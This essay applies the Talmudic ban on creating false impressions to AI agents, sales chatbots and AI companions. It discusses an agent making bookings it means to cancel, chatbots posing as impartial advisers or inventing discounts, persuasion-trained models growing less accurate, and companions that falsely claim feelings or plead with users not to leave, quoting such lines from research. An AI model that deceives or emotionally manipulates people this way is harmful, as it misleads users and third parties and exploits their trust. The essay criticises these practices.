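Maimonides explicitly distinguished between causing a non-Jew's mistake and benefiting from it. He compared the mistake to lost property, which a Jew could keep because the Torah requires him to return only what his "brother" has lost. The Jew could benefit only if the non-Jew made the mistake on his own. He also had to say that he was relying on the non-Jew's calculation, because the non-Jew might be testing his honesty, and God's name could suffer.

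Isser Zalman Meltzer, a twentieth-century Jerusalem rabbi, asked whether the ban on causing an error is also only about God's name. He answered no in Sefaria's *Even Ha'azel on Mishneh Torah, Robbery and Lost Property 11:5*, because Maimonides elsewhere based the ban on the verse about reckoning with the slave's owner. He added that the comparison with lost property can't excuse trickery, because a man who loses something does so without anyone else causing it.

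Tosafot and the Tur, the fourteenth-century code on which Karo modelled his own, were more permissive and allowed a Jew to trick a non-Jew in a calculation if the non-Jew would not notice. Solomon Luria, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi, rejected this and compared paying less than the agreed price to taking the goods by force. Moses Isserles, who added the customs of northern and eastern European Jews to the Shulchan Arukh, recorded both opinions. Joshua Falk explained that the stricter opinion relies on the ban on genevat da'at. Presumably the reasoning is that if a Jew may not give a non-Jew even a harmless false impression, he certainly may not cheat him out of money.

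The Kitzur Shulchan Arukh takes the stricter view of purchases. In the translation on Aspaqlaria, a Jew who buys something from a non-Jew may not trick him over the sum, because that is like stealing the object. He also may not mislead him, even when no money is lost. But if the non-Jew makes a mistake on his own, the Jew may keep quiet as long as this does not disgrace God's name, although it is "appropriate" to tell him, "I am relying on your calculations." The Kitzur also lets a Jew evade a debt to a non-Jew who will never find out.

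Micha Berger, who writes Aspaqlaria, points out that a Jew may make money from a non-Jew's honest mistake, but may not leave him with a false belief that makes no practical difference to him, such as thinking that his meat would be kosher for Jews. Berger concludes that the right to knowledge is enforced more strictly than the right to property.

This is a good observation, but the two cases also differ in who caused the mistake. Berger thinks a Jew who usually sells kosher meat misleads his customer just by selling him non-kosher meat, whereas the buyer of a mispriced bowl does nothing to mislead the seller. The right not to be misled is therefore broader than the property rule, but it does not include a general right to be corrected. The butchers who announced meat "for the soldiers" are an awkward case for Berger, because their customers also assumed the meat was kosher and the Talmud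 did not require the butchers to correct them.

A later authority, the Sha'ar Mishpat, discussed a non-Jew who gives a Jew money to buy merchandise. If the Jew makes a profit, he need not hand it over, because the law of agency did not apply between Jews and non-Jews. But the Sha'ar Mishpat considered keeping the profit no better than genevat da'at and forbade it, so the ban protected the investor even though he had no claim under property law.

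### Stricter views

Some authorities wanted Jews to go further. Moses of Coucy, author of the Semag, wrote that he had preached to the Jews of Spain and other countries that they must not lie to Jews or non-Jews, or mislead them in any matter (quoted in Yafit Clymer's 2024 collection of sources, *Stealing from a gentile*). He argued that when God redeems the Jews, other nations should be able to see that they deserved it, and that if Jews cheat, the nations will say God chose thieves. He also thought God had scattered the Jews among the nations to attract converts, and that nobody would want to join a community of cheats.

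Clymer also includes Rabbenu Bachya, a Spanish commentator of about 1300, who cited the biblical story in which Jacob's sons find their money back in their sacks after buying grain in Egypt. Jacob told them to return it in case the Egyptians had made a mistake. Bachya reasoned that if Jacob would not exploit such an error before the Torah was given, Jews, who have the Torah, should be even more careful.

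Meiri changed the rule itself. He thought the Talmud let Jews keep lost property and profit from errors only when the other person was "not bound by religious behavior". In his view, Jews had to treat members of nations that had religion and worshipped God in some form "like complete Jews" in these matters, even if their beliefs were far from Jewish ones. So if a Christian customer miscounted, a Jewish seller would have to tell him.

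Bazak reports that the usual codes did not adopt this position. The Shulchan Arukh instead followed Maimonides, who thought it wrong even to return a non-Jew's lost property, unless the finder wanted to bring credit to the Jews or avoid disgracing God's name. His reason was that returning it strengthens "the wicked peoples of the world". Moses Rivkes, a seventeenth-century scholar from Vilna, inferred from this wording that Maimonides meant only idolaters. Abraham Isaac Kook, a leading rabbi of the early twentieth century, ruled like Meiri. Moses Sofer said it was a duty to erase Meiri's passage and denied that Meiri could have said it. The denial is unconvincing, since Meiri made the same argument throughout his commentary.

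Meiri's position is generous but conditional. In a passage in Sefaria's *Jews & Gentiles* (2017), he describes the nations it covers as believing in God's existence, unity and power, a condition that might exclude atheists. Kook required only fair laws between people. The ban on genevat da'at doesn't depend on either condition, because it already protects idolaters.

### The queen mother's charity

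In the story from Bava Batra 10b, Ifra Hormiz, the mother of King Shapur of Persia, sent 400 dinars to Rabbi Ami, who refused the money. She then sent it to Rava, who accepted it to keep peace with the government and gave it to poor non-Jews. Rabbi Ami was angry because he thought Jews should not help a nation earn merit and so delay its punishment. Posen Library's *Rava Accepts Money from Ifra Hormiz, the Mother of Shapur II* explains that the people who told Rabbi Ami about the gift had not mentioned where the money went.

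Rava had a political reason for accepting the money, but he may still have deceived the donor. Rashi defends him by saying that people knew Jews supported poor non-Jews along with their own. That defence would be good if Rava had shared the money between the two groups, but it is less convincing if he gave all of it to non-Jews, as the Talmud seems to describe.

The Tur advised Jews in this position to distribute the money secretly, so the king would not hear of it. Falk defended this advice in Sefaria's *Drisha, Yoreh De'ah 254:1*. He wrote that the king might not want poor non-Jews to have the money, but that this isn't genevat da'at because nobody knows for certain that the king insists on Jewish recipients. This is hard to accept, because a treasurer who hides a payment in case the donor objects has a fair idea of what the donor believes. Falk's defence makes more sense as advice to a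 vulnerable minority than as a general rule for charities.

### People an AI agent deals with

A company that forbids its AI to mislead people could apply the rule only to paying customers, or to everyone who uses the AI. Neither version would cover the people an AI agent emails, phones or negotiates with on a user's behalf. These people have not chosen the system and may have no way to complain about it.

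The Talmud's rule also protects people who are not paying customers, such as the dinner guest, the mourner and the man who received the thigh. In the story of the ferryman, Shmuel's attendant deceived the ferryman on Shmuel's behalf. Ten Minutes of Talmud's *Fraud without Money* (2016) considers whether Shmuel was angry at the deception itself or because it reflected on him. In My Jewish Learning's interpretation, he was angry that his attendant would treat any human being that way. It adds that the people who work for us represent us to the public. On either reading, working for Shmuel and not for the ferryman did not excuse the attendant's deception.

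Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a table for four on Saturday night. The agent books three restaurants, intending to cancel two of them an hour beforehand. The user gets his choice of restaurant, but each restaurant expects four people and turns others away. The restaurants know that some guests cancel, but they have no reason to suspect that the agent will probably cancel this booking. The agent has misled them on its user's behalf, much as the attendant misled the ferryman.

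The rule does not require an agent to tell the other side everything. If a user is willing to pay up to $900 for a sofa, his agent may keep that to itself, because the seller expects buyers to keep their limits private. But the agent may not invent a rival offer of $700.

Cases where the other side makes the mistake are harder. Suppose an agent orders 120 chairs at $50 each, but the supplier invoices for only 100, so the bill is $5,000 instead of $6,000. The table applies the rulings on non-Jews to this case, assuming the supplier is not Jewish.

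| Authority | The agent tricks the supplier into the mistake | The supplier makes the mistake unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Tosafot and the Tur | Permitted if the supplier will not notice | Permitted |
| Maimonides | Forbidden | Permitted if the agent says it is relying on the supplier's figures |
| Kitzur Shulchan Arukh | Forbidden | Permitted if God's name is not disgraced, though the agent should say it is relying on the supplier's figures |
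| Meiri, for nations with religion and law | Forbidden | The agent must point out the mistake |

Maimonides' solution would not work well for an AI. He has the buyer tell the seller that he does not know the right amount and will pay whatever the seller says. An agent that has checked the invoice against the order knows the right amount, so saying this would mislead the supplier. Saying only "we are relying on your figures" would be little better, since it suggests that the agent has not checked them. A company that wants its agents to be honest with suppliers should prefer Meiri's rule and apply it whatever the supplier believes about God.

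### Can a religious rule be a public standard?

People of many religions and none use AI, so it may seem wrong to give AI a rule from one religion's law. Moses of Coucy's hopes of redemption and converts will not persuade a Hindu or an atheist, nor will the honour of God's name.

One reply is that Shmuel's rule explicitly protects non-Jews. He did not make it depend on the ferryman's beliefs or on whether his nation had good laws. The rule applies to everyone, though not all of the discussion was written for the benefit of non-Jews. The editors' first explanations of the cut thigh are about protecting Jews from forbidden meat.

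The rule can also be justified without religious premises. Berger thinks it treats knowledge as a right, and says that halakhah rarely works in terms of rights. A misled person makes plans, spends money and chooses friends based on false beliefs, so he has a reason to object whether or not he believes that God objects too.

A critic could still say that a company would be choosing the attractive part of Jewish law and ignoring the case of the golden bowl. That is true, and would matter if the company claimed to follow halakhah. A company that only wants a good standard for its AI is free to choose which parts to use, but it should not present the ban as proof that Jewish law always treated outsiders equally.

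The company should also not base its rule against misleading outsiders on reputation alone. The authorities who objected to trickery only because it could disgrace God's name allowed it when the victim would not find out. Bad publicity is the secular equivalent of that disgrace, so a company concerned only with its reputation would have the same excuse for deception that is unlikely to be discovered. For example, a restaurant left with an empty table will rarely discover that an AI made the reservation without intending anyone to use it.

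## How far may a seller, or an AI that sells, persuade?

Puffery is sales praise so vague or exaggerated that nobody expects buyers to take it literally, such as "whiter than white" or "fit for an emperor". If buyers ignore a slogan, it leaves no false impression and isn't genevat da'at. Modern writers on Jewish business ethics mostly accept this, but they disagree about which claims buyers ignore.

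Aaron Levine, a rabbi who headed the economics department at Yeshiva University, wrote some of the fullest treatments of this question. *Advertising and Halacha* (Jachter, 1996) summarises the chapter on advertising in Levine's *Economics and Jewish Law*. According to Publishers Weekly, Levine's later book of case studies applies American and Jewish law to advertising, salesmanship and pricing. Hershey Friedman, a business professor at Brooklyn College, collected the opinions of Levine and others in an essay on genevat da'at. Asher Meir, an economist and rabbi, answered readers' questions in a column for Aish.

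### Exaggerations and misleading truths

Levine permitted exaggeration that everyone recognises. In Jachter's example, a company may advertise the cleaner Ajax as "cleaning like a white tornado". Jewish law normally ignores what a party to a deal thinks but doesn't say, but it does consider a thought that everybody shares, and everybody understands that the tornado is a figure of speech. Children need more protection because they may miss the exaggeration.

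In Din Online's *Lying when advertising* (2022), a rabbi gives a would-be copywriter similar advice. He allows slight exaggeration because readers discount it and end up with the right idea. By this reasoning, a company could advertise ten hours of battery life for a phone that lasts nine, if buyers took ten to mean nine. But the argument is safer for adjectives than for numbers, because some buyers would believe the ten, and others would take a competitor's honest claim of nine hours to mean eight.

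The same rabbi forbids the copywriter to invent a story about how the product solved somebody's problem. He argues that advertisers would leave such stories out if they thought buyers gave them no weight. This is a good argument, but it also weakens the case for allowing puffery, since companies pay for slogans too. One answer is that the tornado can make people remember Ajax without making them believe anything false about it, while an invented customer helps only if readers think he exists.

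Several of the claims Levine objects to are true. Folger's advertised its coffee as "mountain grown", though all coffee is. The airline TWA renamed its first-class cabin "Ambassador Service", trademarked the name, and advertised itself as the only airline to offer it. Levine thought both companies gave a false impression of being unique. Jachter mentions a food package with "fat free" in large letters and "97%" in tiny ones above.

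A seller can also mislead without a slogan. Friedman cites a rule in the Tosefta that forbids shopkeepers from sprinkling their shops with wine or oil. Several commentators explain that customers who smell fine wine may think all the wine in the shop is as good.

Claims that a product is the best are harder to classify. In Friedman's summary, Levine thought that even puffery is genevat da'at if it leads buyers to expect something the product can't deliver. Friedman also cites a writer who forbids "the best model of its kind" and "the cheapest prices in town" if they are untrue. Meir lets a salesman compare horsepower or warranties, which a customer can check, but thinks that vague claims of superiority are appropriate only for an impartial adviser. This differs from consumer law, under which a vague boast is usually safer for the seller than a precise claim.

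### Discounts, deadlines and bait

Friedman cites a ruling against advertising "Watches normally $39.99, now only $19.99" when $39.99 is just the manufacturer's suggested price. Meir likewise says that "50% off" is genevat da'at if the shop temporarily raised the price in order to cut it. The customer knows exactly what he is buying and how much he is paying, and has no legal claim, but he wrongly thinks he has found a bargain.

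In another Aish column, Meir suggests that a customer might have a claim if he bought only because of the false discount. He compares this to a case in the Jerusalem Talmud in which an employer hires workers for five coins by telling them that their friends accepted five, when the friends were getting more. Most leading authorities ruled that the agreement was void.

In *May a Seller Falsely Claim That a Product is on Sale?*, Weg disagrees that a false "on sale" claim is genevat da'at, because the seller has not misled the customer about the quality or the price, or pretended to do him a favour. He thinks a false "special 20% discount" just for one customer is genevat da'at, because that customer will feel indebted. Weg still tells sellers to avoid false "on sale" claims, since they are dishonest in other ways.

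Weg, like Rashi, asks whether the seller gains unearned gratitude. Meir reasons more like Meiri, asking whether the customer misunderstands the deal. Weg's position is hard to accept even on the facts, since a customer who believes the sale is real is wrong about what the item usually costs.

Levine did consider buyers' gratitude in ordinary sales. He wrote that a shop with unpopular stock should advertise a "clearance sale" rather than a "discount sale", because a discount suggests that the shop is being generous. Few shoppers today would see a discount that way, and this is probably his least convincing ruling.

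Even a sincere comparison can mislead. A mail-order firm told Meir that it sometimes estimated what shops would charge so that it could advertise a discount. He told the firm to label the figure as an estimate and ideally to explain the calculation. If the firm just assumes that shops charge 25% more than it does, it can advertise an $80 lamp as 20% off a store price of $100, but the customer learns nothing about what shops actually charge.

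The writers also differ about false deadlines. Friedman cites a ruling against falsely advertising the last day of a sale. Din Online calls invented limits on time or quantity a grey area. It permits them if everybody knows that advertisers don't mean them, but forbids them if advertisers often mean what they say. By that test, an online shop may not use a countdown that restarts when it reaches zero, because other shops' deadlines are real and customers can't tell the difference. Ari Enkin writes in The Jewish Press that a seller may not invent a rival customer either.

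In a bait and switch, a shop advertises a bargain to attract customers and then sells them something more expensive. Yated Ne'eman's *Bait and Switch* distinguishes the illegal form, in which the bargain never existed, from a legal one, in which the shop has the item but pushes customers to buy something else. The article disapproves of both and tells a story about Yaakov Kamenetzky, a leading American rabbi. A student held out a sweet to his small child to show Kamenetzky how the child had learned to walk, then stepped back as the child came closer to make him walk further. Kamenetzky told the father to return to where he had been standing and hand over the sweet.

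The legal form is close to the insincere dinner invitation that Rabbi Meir forbade. A shop that advertises a $300 laptop but tells its staff to talk every customer out of buying it is making an offer it hopes nobody will accept. But if the staff would gladly sell the laptop, and mention a better one because it suits the customer, they haven't misled him.

### Sellers who pose as advisers

Asher Meir compares a seller to a lawyer, who has to be honest but not impartial. The customer is like the judge and knows that the seller wants to make the sale. So a shop does not have to tell a customer that a competitor has something cheaper, but it must disclose defects and may not exploit the customer's mistake about what a product can do.

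Meir bases an adviser's duty to be impartial on Leviticus 19:14, "Don't place an obstacle before the blind". Rashi's example is someone who advises a man to sell his field and buy a donkey while secretly planning to buy the field himself. A salesman who says things like "trust me" or "I recommend", or emphasizes that he went to the same college as the customer, may suggest that he is on the customer's side. Meir thinks he would then have to be impartial, which is almost impossible for a salesman.

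In a column about an estate agent who refers clients to a lawyer friend, Meir permits paid recommendations but not hidden interests. The agent can satisfy this rule by saying "I have a friend who is very experienced in these contracts". Friedman reports that Levine considered a paid endorsement genevat da'at if the public believes the expert is objective.

Din Online's *Is affiliate marketing kosher?* (2020) is more lenient. The question was about people who post product links in Facebook groups and earn a commission on each sale. The rabbi who replied thought they need not disclose the commission, because commissions are normal, the buyer pays the same price either way, and a shopkeeper doesn't announce that he makes a profit. But a shopkeeper is obviously selling, while someone who posts links in a Facebook group may look like any other member. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thinks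 people would want to know if someone recommending a product had received money from the company. If so, buyers who have no reason to suspect a commission haven't misled themselves.

Meir also objected to companies that paid people to pose as satisfied customers in online chat rooms, even if the posters sincerely liked the product. He wrote in Aish that it is "shameful to exploit friendships in order to generate sales". For the same reason, he told a newspaper to label an advertisement written to look like an article. He added that the best publications refuse such advertisements even with a label, because the format makes the advertisements more credible and the real articles less credible.

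A seller can also seem impartial by comparing products selectively. An advertisement for Baby Orajel, a gel for teething pain, pointed out that the gel works within a minute while Children's Tylenol can take thirty, but left out that the gel wears off much sooner. Levine called this genevat da'at. Jacob Blumenthal, a Conservative rabbi, goes further in the Rabbinical Assembly's *The Halakhah of Advertising*, writing that concealing a competitor's advantages may be as deceptive as concealing one's own product's flaws.

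Taken literally, Blumenthal's rule would forbid the silence that Meir allows. Meir is more convincing about a shop that only sells its own goods, since nobody expects it to describe other shops' goods. But once a company compares its product with a competitor's, buyers may expect the comparison to include anything important about the feature being compared. For example, a parent choosing between two painkillers cares how long the relief lasts as well as how soon it starts.

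### The reasonable consumer

Levine judged misunderstandings by what a "reasonable man" would think. As Friedman quotes him, a seller must "disabuse the customer of his reasonable misperception about the product", but need not correct errors that sensible people wouldn't make. This applies Tosafot's test for the self-deceived listener to shoppers. Meir similarly asks for wording that the "average customer" will understand.

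Consumer law uses much the same standard. *Advertisements and sales puffery*, from Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, gives the example of a café that advertises "the best coffee in town", a claim on which a reasonable consumer is unlikely to rely. United States law treats a false claim more severely if someone can check it. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) explains that courts presume deception if an advertisement is literally false, as when a company falsely claims to be the only maker of BPA-free bottles. A true advertisement can also be unlawful if it is misleading, so a court might agree with Levine about TWA.

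The two standards differ more in how they establish what buyers believe. In *On Puffery*, Tushnet (2019) argues that American courts assume without evidence that consumers don't rely on puffery. She thinks this assumption is really a judgement about how consumers ought to behave. She quotes the judge Learned Hand, who wrote that a man who takes such talk seriously "suffers from his own credulity". In *Legal Tolerance Toward the Business Lie and the Puffery Defense*, Browne, Hale and Cosgrove also question the defence, beginning with slogans that competitors have challenged as false, including "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza" and "America's Favorite Pasta".

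According to Jachter, Levine recommended that companies test advertisements on focus groups to see whether anyone was deceived. Jachter adds that in a society run by Jewish law, rabbinical courts should monitor advertising, just as Maimonides said they should send agents to inspect weights and prices in the market. Under Levine's approach, if a company's own tests showed that a third of buyers believed a slogan, the company could hardly argue that no sensible person would believe it.

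Not every regulator treats puffery as a complete defence. New Zealand's Commerce Commission warns in *Jargon, exaggerations and puffery* that even a clear exaggeration may break the law if it misleads consumers.

### When the seller is an AI

A shop's chatbot is a seller by Asher Meir's definition, as long as customers know it belongs to the shop. The shop may have it describe only the shop's own products. A general assistant is different, because a user who asks it which vacuum cleaner to buy wants advice. Suppose two models are equally good, and the assistant recommends the $240 one, which earns its company an 8% commission, instead of the $200 one, which earns 3%. The company makes $19.20 instead of $6, and the user pays $40 more for a vacuum cleaner he thinks the assistant chose on merit.

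Din Online's defence of undisclosed commissions wouldn't cover this case, because it relied partly on the buyer paying the same price and on recommenders believing in what they sell. The defence might work if the two vacuum cleaners cost the same and users generally knew that assistants earned commissions. But users would need to know that the commission could change the assistant's answer, not just that the company makes money somehow.

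Advertisements inside conversations raise the same problem Meir saw in newspapers. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that the law should forbid companies from inserting undisclosed promotion into conversations with AI companions, which are chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users see these conversations as personal, so they don't read a recommendation as an advertisement. Figueroa points out that companies might add such promotion even when users already pay for the service, and that the loss to each user may look trivial although the total is large.

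Figueroa's argument comes from consumer law and a theory of privacy, but it fits genevat da'at well. If a companion mentions a brand of tea while comforting a user, the user will probably think it is trying to help and be grateful. A label would correct his mistake about who paid for the mention. But Meir's warning about labelled articles still applies, because the friendly conversation may make the advertisement more credible than a banner. A companion that says "as your friend, I'd get the premium plan" makes the salesman's claim to be on the customer's side. This creates a false impression if the company wrote the pitch to raise its revenue, whatever one thinks of a chatbot calling itself a friend.

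Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people effectively, though the best-known ones concern politics, not shopping. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short debates with either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people.

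In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, also published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report three larger experiments. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Personalisation mattered less than how they trained and instructed the models. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

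The two studies seem to differ on how much personalisation helps, and the models they tested are now well behind the best available. For genevat da'at, the finding about accuracy matters more. A company that trains a chatbot to maximise sales may get one that misleads customers, even if nobody told it to. Once the company knows this, it can't defend itself by saying that it never intended any particular false claim.

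### Puffery chosen for one person

The defence of puffery depends on most of the audience not believing it. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement promising that an online course "will change your life", and 20 of them believe it. The company can say that 98% of its audience understood the slogan correctly. But if an AI works out from people's conversations who is likely to believe the same promise, and makes it only to those 20, it misleads its whole audience.

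The fair test of a sales claim is how a person with this customer's history would understand it. A man who has told a chatbot about forty failed job applications may hear "will change your life" as a prediction that he will find work. A test based on the average customer, such as a focus group of ordinary buyers, wouldn't reveal that.

Rava did nothing to encourage Mar Zutra's mistake, while this company chose the customer because he would make one. The company could still reply that a credulous adult misleads himself, as Mar Zutra did, but its case is weaker. Levine also thought that a seller's duty depends on what he knows. As Jachter reports, a seller need not investigate whether a buyer can afford something expensive, but he may not urge him to buy it if he knows that he can't. That rule comes from the prohibition on placing a stumbling block, but the same reasoning applies to creating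 false impressions. When a chatbot has talked to one customer for an hour, the conversation often reveals whether he will take its claims literally, which a seller addressing a crowd can't know about each listener.

Personalisation can also make selling more honest. The same chatbot could tell the man that the course teaches spreadsheets and that none of the jobs he wants requires them.

### Selling a mattress

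Suppose a shop's chatbot is selling a $900 mattress to Dan, who has told it that his back hurts and that he is behind on his rent. The table applies the writers' views to what the chatbot tells him.

| What the chatbot says | What is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "It's like sleeping on a cloud." | It is a soft foam mattress. | Permitted. Dan knows what mattresses are like. |
| "It has a ten-year guarantee, and the Norland has five." | Both figures are right, but only the Norland comes with a free trial. | Disputed. Meir allows comparisons that a customer can check, while Blumenthal might object to the silence about the trial. |
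| "It's the best mattress you can buy." | The shop has no evidence for this. | Disputed. Consumer law would probably treat it as puffery, but Meir objects to vague claims of superiority. |
| "It's on sale this week." | It costs $900 all year. | Forbidden, though Weg would not call it genevat da'at. |
| "I've taken $100 off, just for you." | Everyone pays $900. | Forbidden as genevat da'at, even for Weg. |
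| "There are only two left." | There are forty in the warehouse. | Forbidden, unless customers know not to take such claims literally. |
| "You'll wake up a new man." | Nothing suggests that it helps with back pain. | Probably forbidden here. Most buyers would ignore it, but Dan may take it as a promise about his back. |
| "Trust me, I'd choose this over the cheaper one." | The shop has told the chatbot to push the mattress with the higher profit. | Forbidden, because it poses as an impartial adviser. |
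| "You can pay $41 a month for 24 months, which is $984 in all." | This is correct. | Not genevat da'at, but urging Dan to accept may be wrong for another reason. |

The chatbot could fix most of the forbidden claims with small changes. It could say that the price is the same all year, that the shop has plenty in stock, and that it works for the shop. To correct the remark about a new man, it would have to tell Dan that it has no evidence the mattress will help his back, which might lose the sale.

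### Accurate persuasion

The offer of monthly payments doesn't mislead Dan, because he knows the total and that the credit costs him $84. If the chatbot urges him to accept although it knows he can't afford it, Levine's objection based on the ban on stumbling blocks applies. Levine also thought companies should not advertise luxuries in the mass media because the advertisements make people envious, which they do even when every word is true.

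A seller does not necessarily do wrong by using an advertisement to make people want something new. Meir (2012), in *Is That Ad Unethical?*, defends sellers who persuade people to want things they had never considered. He cites the advertising pioneer Bruce Barton, who wrote that the sewing machine "nearly rusted away" before anyone persuaded American women to use it. Meir also points out that Jewish charity law treats needs as changing from one generation to the next.

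In a harder case, a user tells a food-delivery assistant that he is trying to stop ordering takeaways and usually gives in around midnight. At midnight it sends him a genuine discount on his favourite meal. He understands the offer, the price and who is selling, so the assistant has not deceived him about any of them.

Extending the ban on genevat da'at to the midnight discount would turn it into a general rule against manipulation, which the Talmud's cases don't support. Meir's translation of the term as "stealing judgment" sounds broad enough to include the discount, and in an Aish column he writes that sellers have clever techniques for getting a customer to "suspend his critical faculties". But in both of his examples there, a false bargain and a misleading use of the word "natural", the customer is mistaken about something. The stumbling-block ban is a better basis for objecting to the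 discount, because it concerns leading someone to act against his own interests. A company that wants its AI to avoid such offers should therefore give it a separate rule against exploiting people's weaknesses.

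## May an AI speak as if it feels and cares?

In Rabbi Meir's example, a host presses his neighbour to come to dinner, knowing he will refuse, and the neighbour is left with a false idea of how much the host likes him. An AI companion that greets a user with "I missed you" can create the same sort of false impression. The user feels wanted and grateful, and may talk for longer or pay for a subscription as a result, but his gratitude is unearned if the AI did not miss him.

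Maimonides' rule that mouth and heart should agree supports the same conclusion, but it is harder to apply because it assumes that the speaker has feelings. If a chatbot feels nothing, it can't mean its words of affection, whereas Rabbi Meir's host could have meant his invitation. The chatbot's words don't express the feelings of anyone at the company either, since nobody there noticed that the user was away.

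The greeting also meets most of the conditions in the working test drawn from Hullin 94a, with the company in the host's place. The company knows how its product works, the user can't look inside it, and the company benefits from his gratitude. It is unclear whether the greeting meets the remaining condition, that he comes to believe something false.

### What companions say

Replika, an app launched in 2017, has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares". In early 2024 a writer for The Monitor Magazine's *Replika* asked it about its feelings. It answered, "I definitely feel emotions", and added that being an AI didn't mean it lacked empathy. Within minutes it had called the writer "amazing" and said several times that it loved them. It said it would "feel sad" if the writer didn't buy a subscription, which cost about $70 a year.

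That was one person's conversation with a model now well out of date, but other observers describe similar behaviour. Luria (2025) writes in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* that Replika's chatbots regularly declare love and desire for their users, and that a Meta chatbot told a Facebook group it had a gifted and disabled child. Smaller touches, such as "Ouch!", "I remember", or a pause as if for thought, can also suggest an inner life.

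*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, they were more likely to rate the companionship as medium than as high or low. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

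### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, never used one, which shows that a company can build a companion without these tactics.

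The researchers then tested the tactics with 1,161 paid participants, who each chatted for fifteen minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave each participant one of six replies, chosen at random, and the participant could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table applies genevat da'at to the replies.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average further messages | Is it genevat da'at? |
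|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 | No |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | Yes, if the user believes any of it |
| Complains that they were just getting to know each other | 43 seconds | 0.98 | Probably, since it implies disappointment |
| Objects that the user is leaving without giving an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | Doubtful, since it is mostly pressure |
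| Pretends to grab the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | No, since nobody believes it, though it is coercive |
| Says it wants to tell the user one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 | Only if it has nothing to tell |

Jessie's plea is the clearest claim of feeling among the five tactics, and it kept people for the shortest time. Promising one more thing worked best, and it involves no claim of emotion. A company could therefore stop its companion from falsely claiming feelings and still use the most effective tactic.

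Concern for its reputation wouldn't stop it either. In a later experiment, the same researchers showed 1,137 people these replies and asked, on a scale of 0 to 100, whether they would stop using such an app. The average answer was about 46 for a neutral goodbye and 70 for the plea. The promise of one more thing made no significant difference.

De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger explained much of the extra chatting, but guilt and enjoyment did not. They had expected guilt to have little effect on people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes. Guilt may have more effect on someone who has confided in an AI companion for months.

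### Attachment and dependence

Studies of longer use have mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

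Other research is more worrying. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) counted 25 instances of harm that accompanied emotional dependence on AI, most involving growing dependency or negative feelings. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

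A person can become attached to an AI companion because it is always available and never gets bored, whether or not it says "I missed you". So the studies can't show how much harm the words do. This would seriously weaken an argument based on harm, but most of the rulings on genevat da'at don't depend on harm.

### The user knows it is a machine

People who download an AI companion know it is an AI, so they can't complain that they were deceived about that. Under Joseph Karo's rule about people who mislead themselves, a company could argue that a user who feels loved by the companion should also have known better.

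But a user can know that he is talking to a machine and still be unsure whether it has feelings. If he asks, and the chatbot says that it definitely feels emotions, the company can hardly blame him for believing it. Rabbenu Tam excused a false claim about a thigh of meat only because the recipient could see the nerve, and a user has no comparable way to check whether a chatbot has feelings.

PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports research in which people felt much less connected to a partner labelled as a machine. But Luria thinks most users already know they aren't talking to a human, and that human-like chatbots make them feel a connection anyway. The people who said goodbye to Jessie knew it was an AI, yet more than half of those who wrote back after the plea were polite, including one who reassured it, "You have been more than enough."

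Guilt toward an AI is better evidence than politeness that a user falsely believes it has feelings, since politeness may be only a habit. The Monitor Magazine found Replika users on Reddit who felt guilty about "abandoning" their companions by deleting their accounts.

Some users don't know that they are talking to a machine. *Stealing Hearts & Data* (Browning, 2026) recounts the death of a retiree who had been confused since a stroke. He fell on his way to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that he took for a young woman, and died three days later. According to Luria, the chatbot had told him that it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. Disclosure laws may help people like him, but users can't learn from a notice that says "this is an AI" whether the AI cares about them.

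### The words are only a convention

When a recorded voice says "We're sorry to keep you waiting", callers don't think the recording feels sorry. A chatbot's "I'm sorry to hear that" could be equally harmless. Joshua Falk allowed similar courtesies when he ruled that a host may invite a reluctant friend once or twice and breaks the rule only if he presses the friend to accept.

Weinbach (1996), in *Weekly Daf #145*, describes an attempt to support Falk's ruling with another Talmudic story. Rabbi Pinchas ben Yair never accepted invitations, partly because some hosts who could afford to feed him didn't really want to. He still called Jews "holy people", and Tosafot thought he included these hosts. One commentary inferred from this that an invitation made only out of courtesy isn't deception. Falk rejected the proof because a guest may accept a half-hearted invitation and get his dinner, whereas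 Rabbi Meir's neighbour is certain to refuse.

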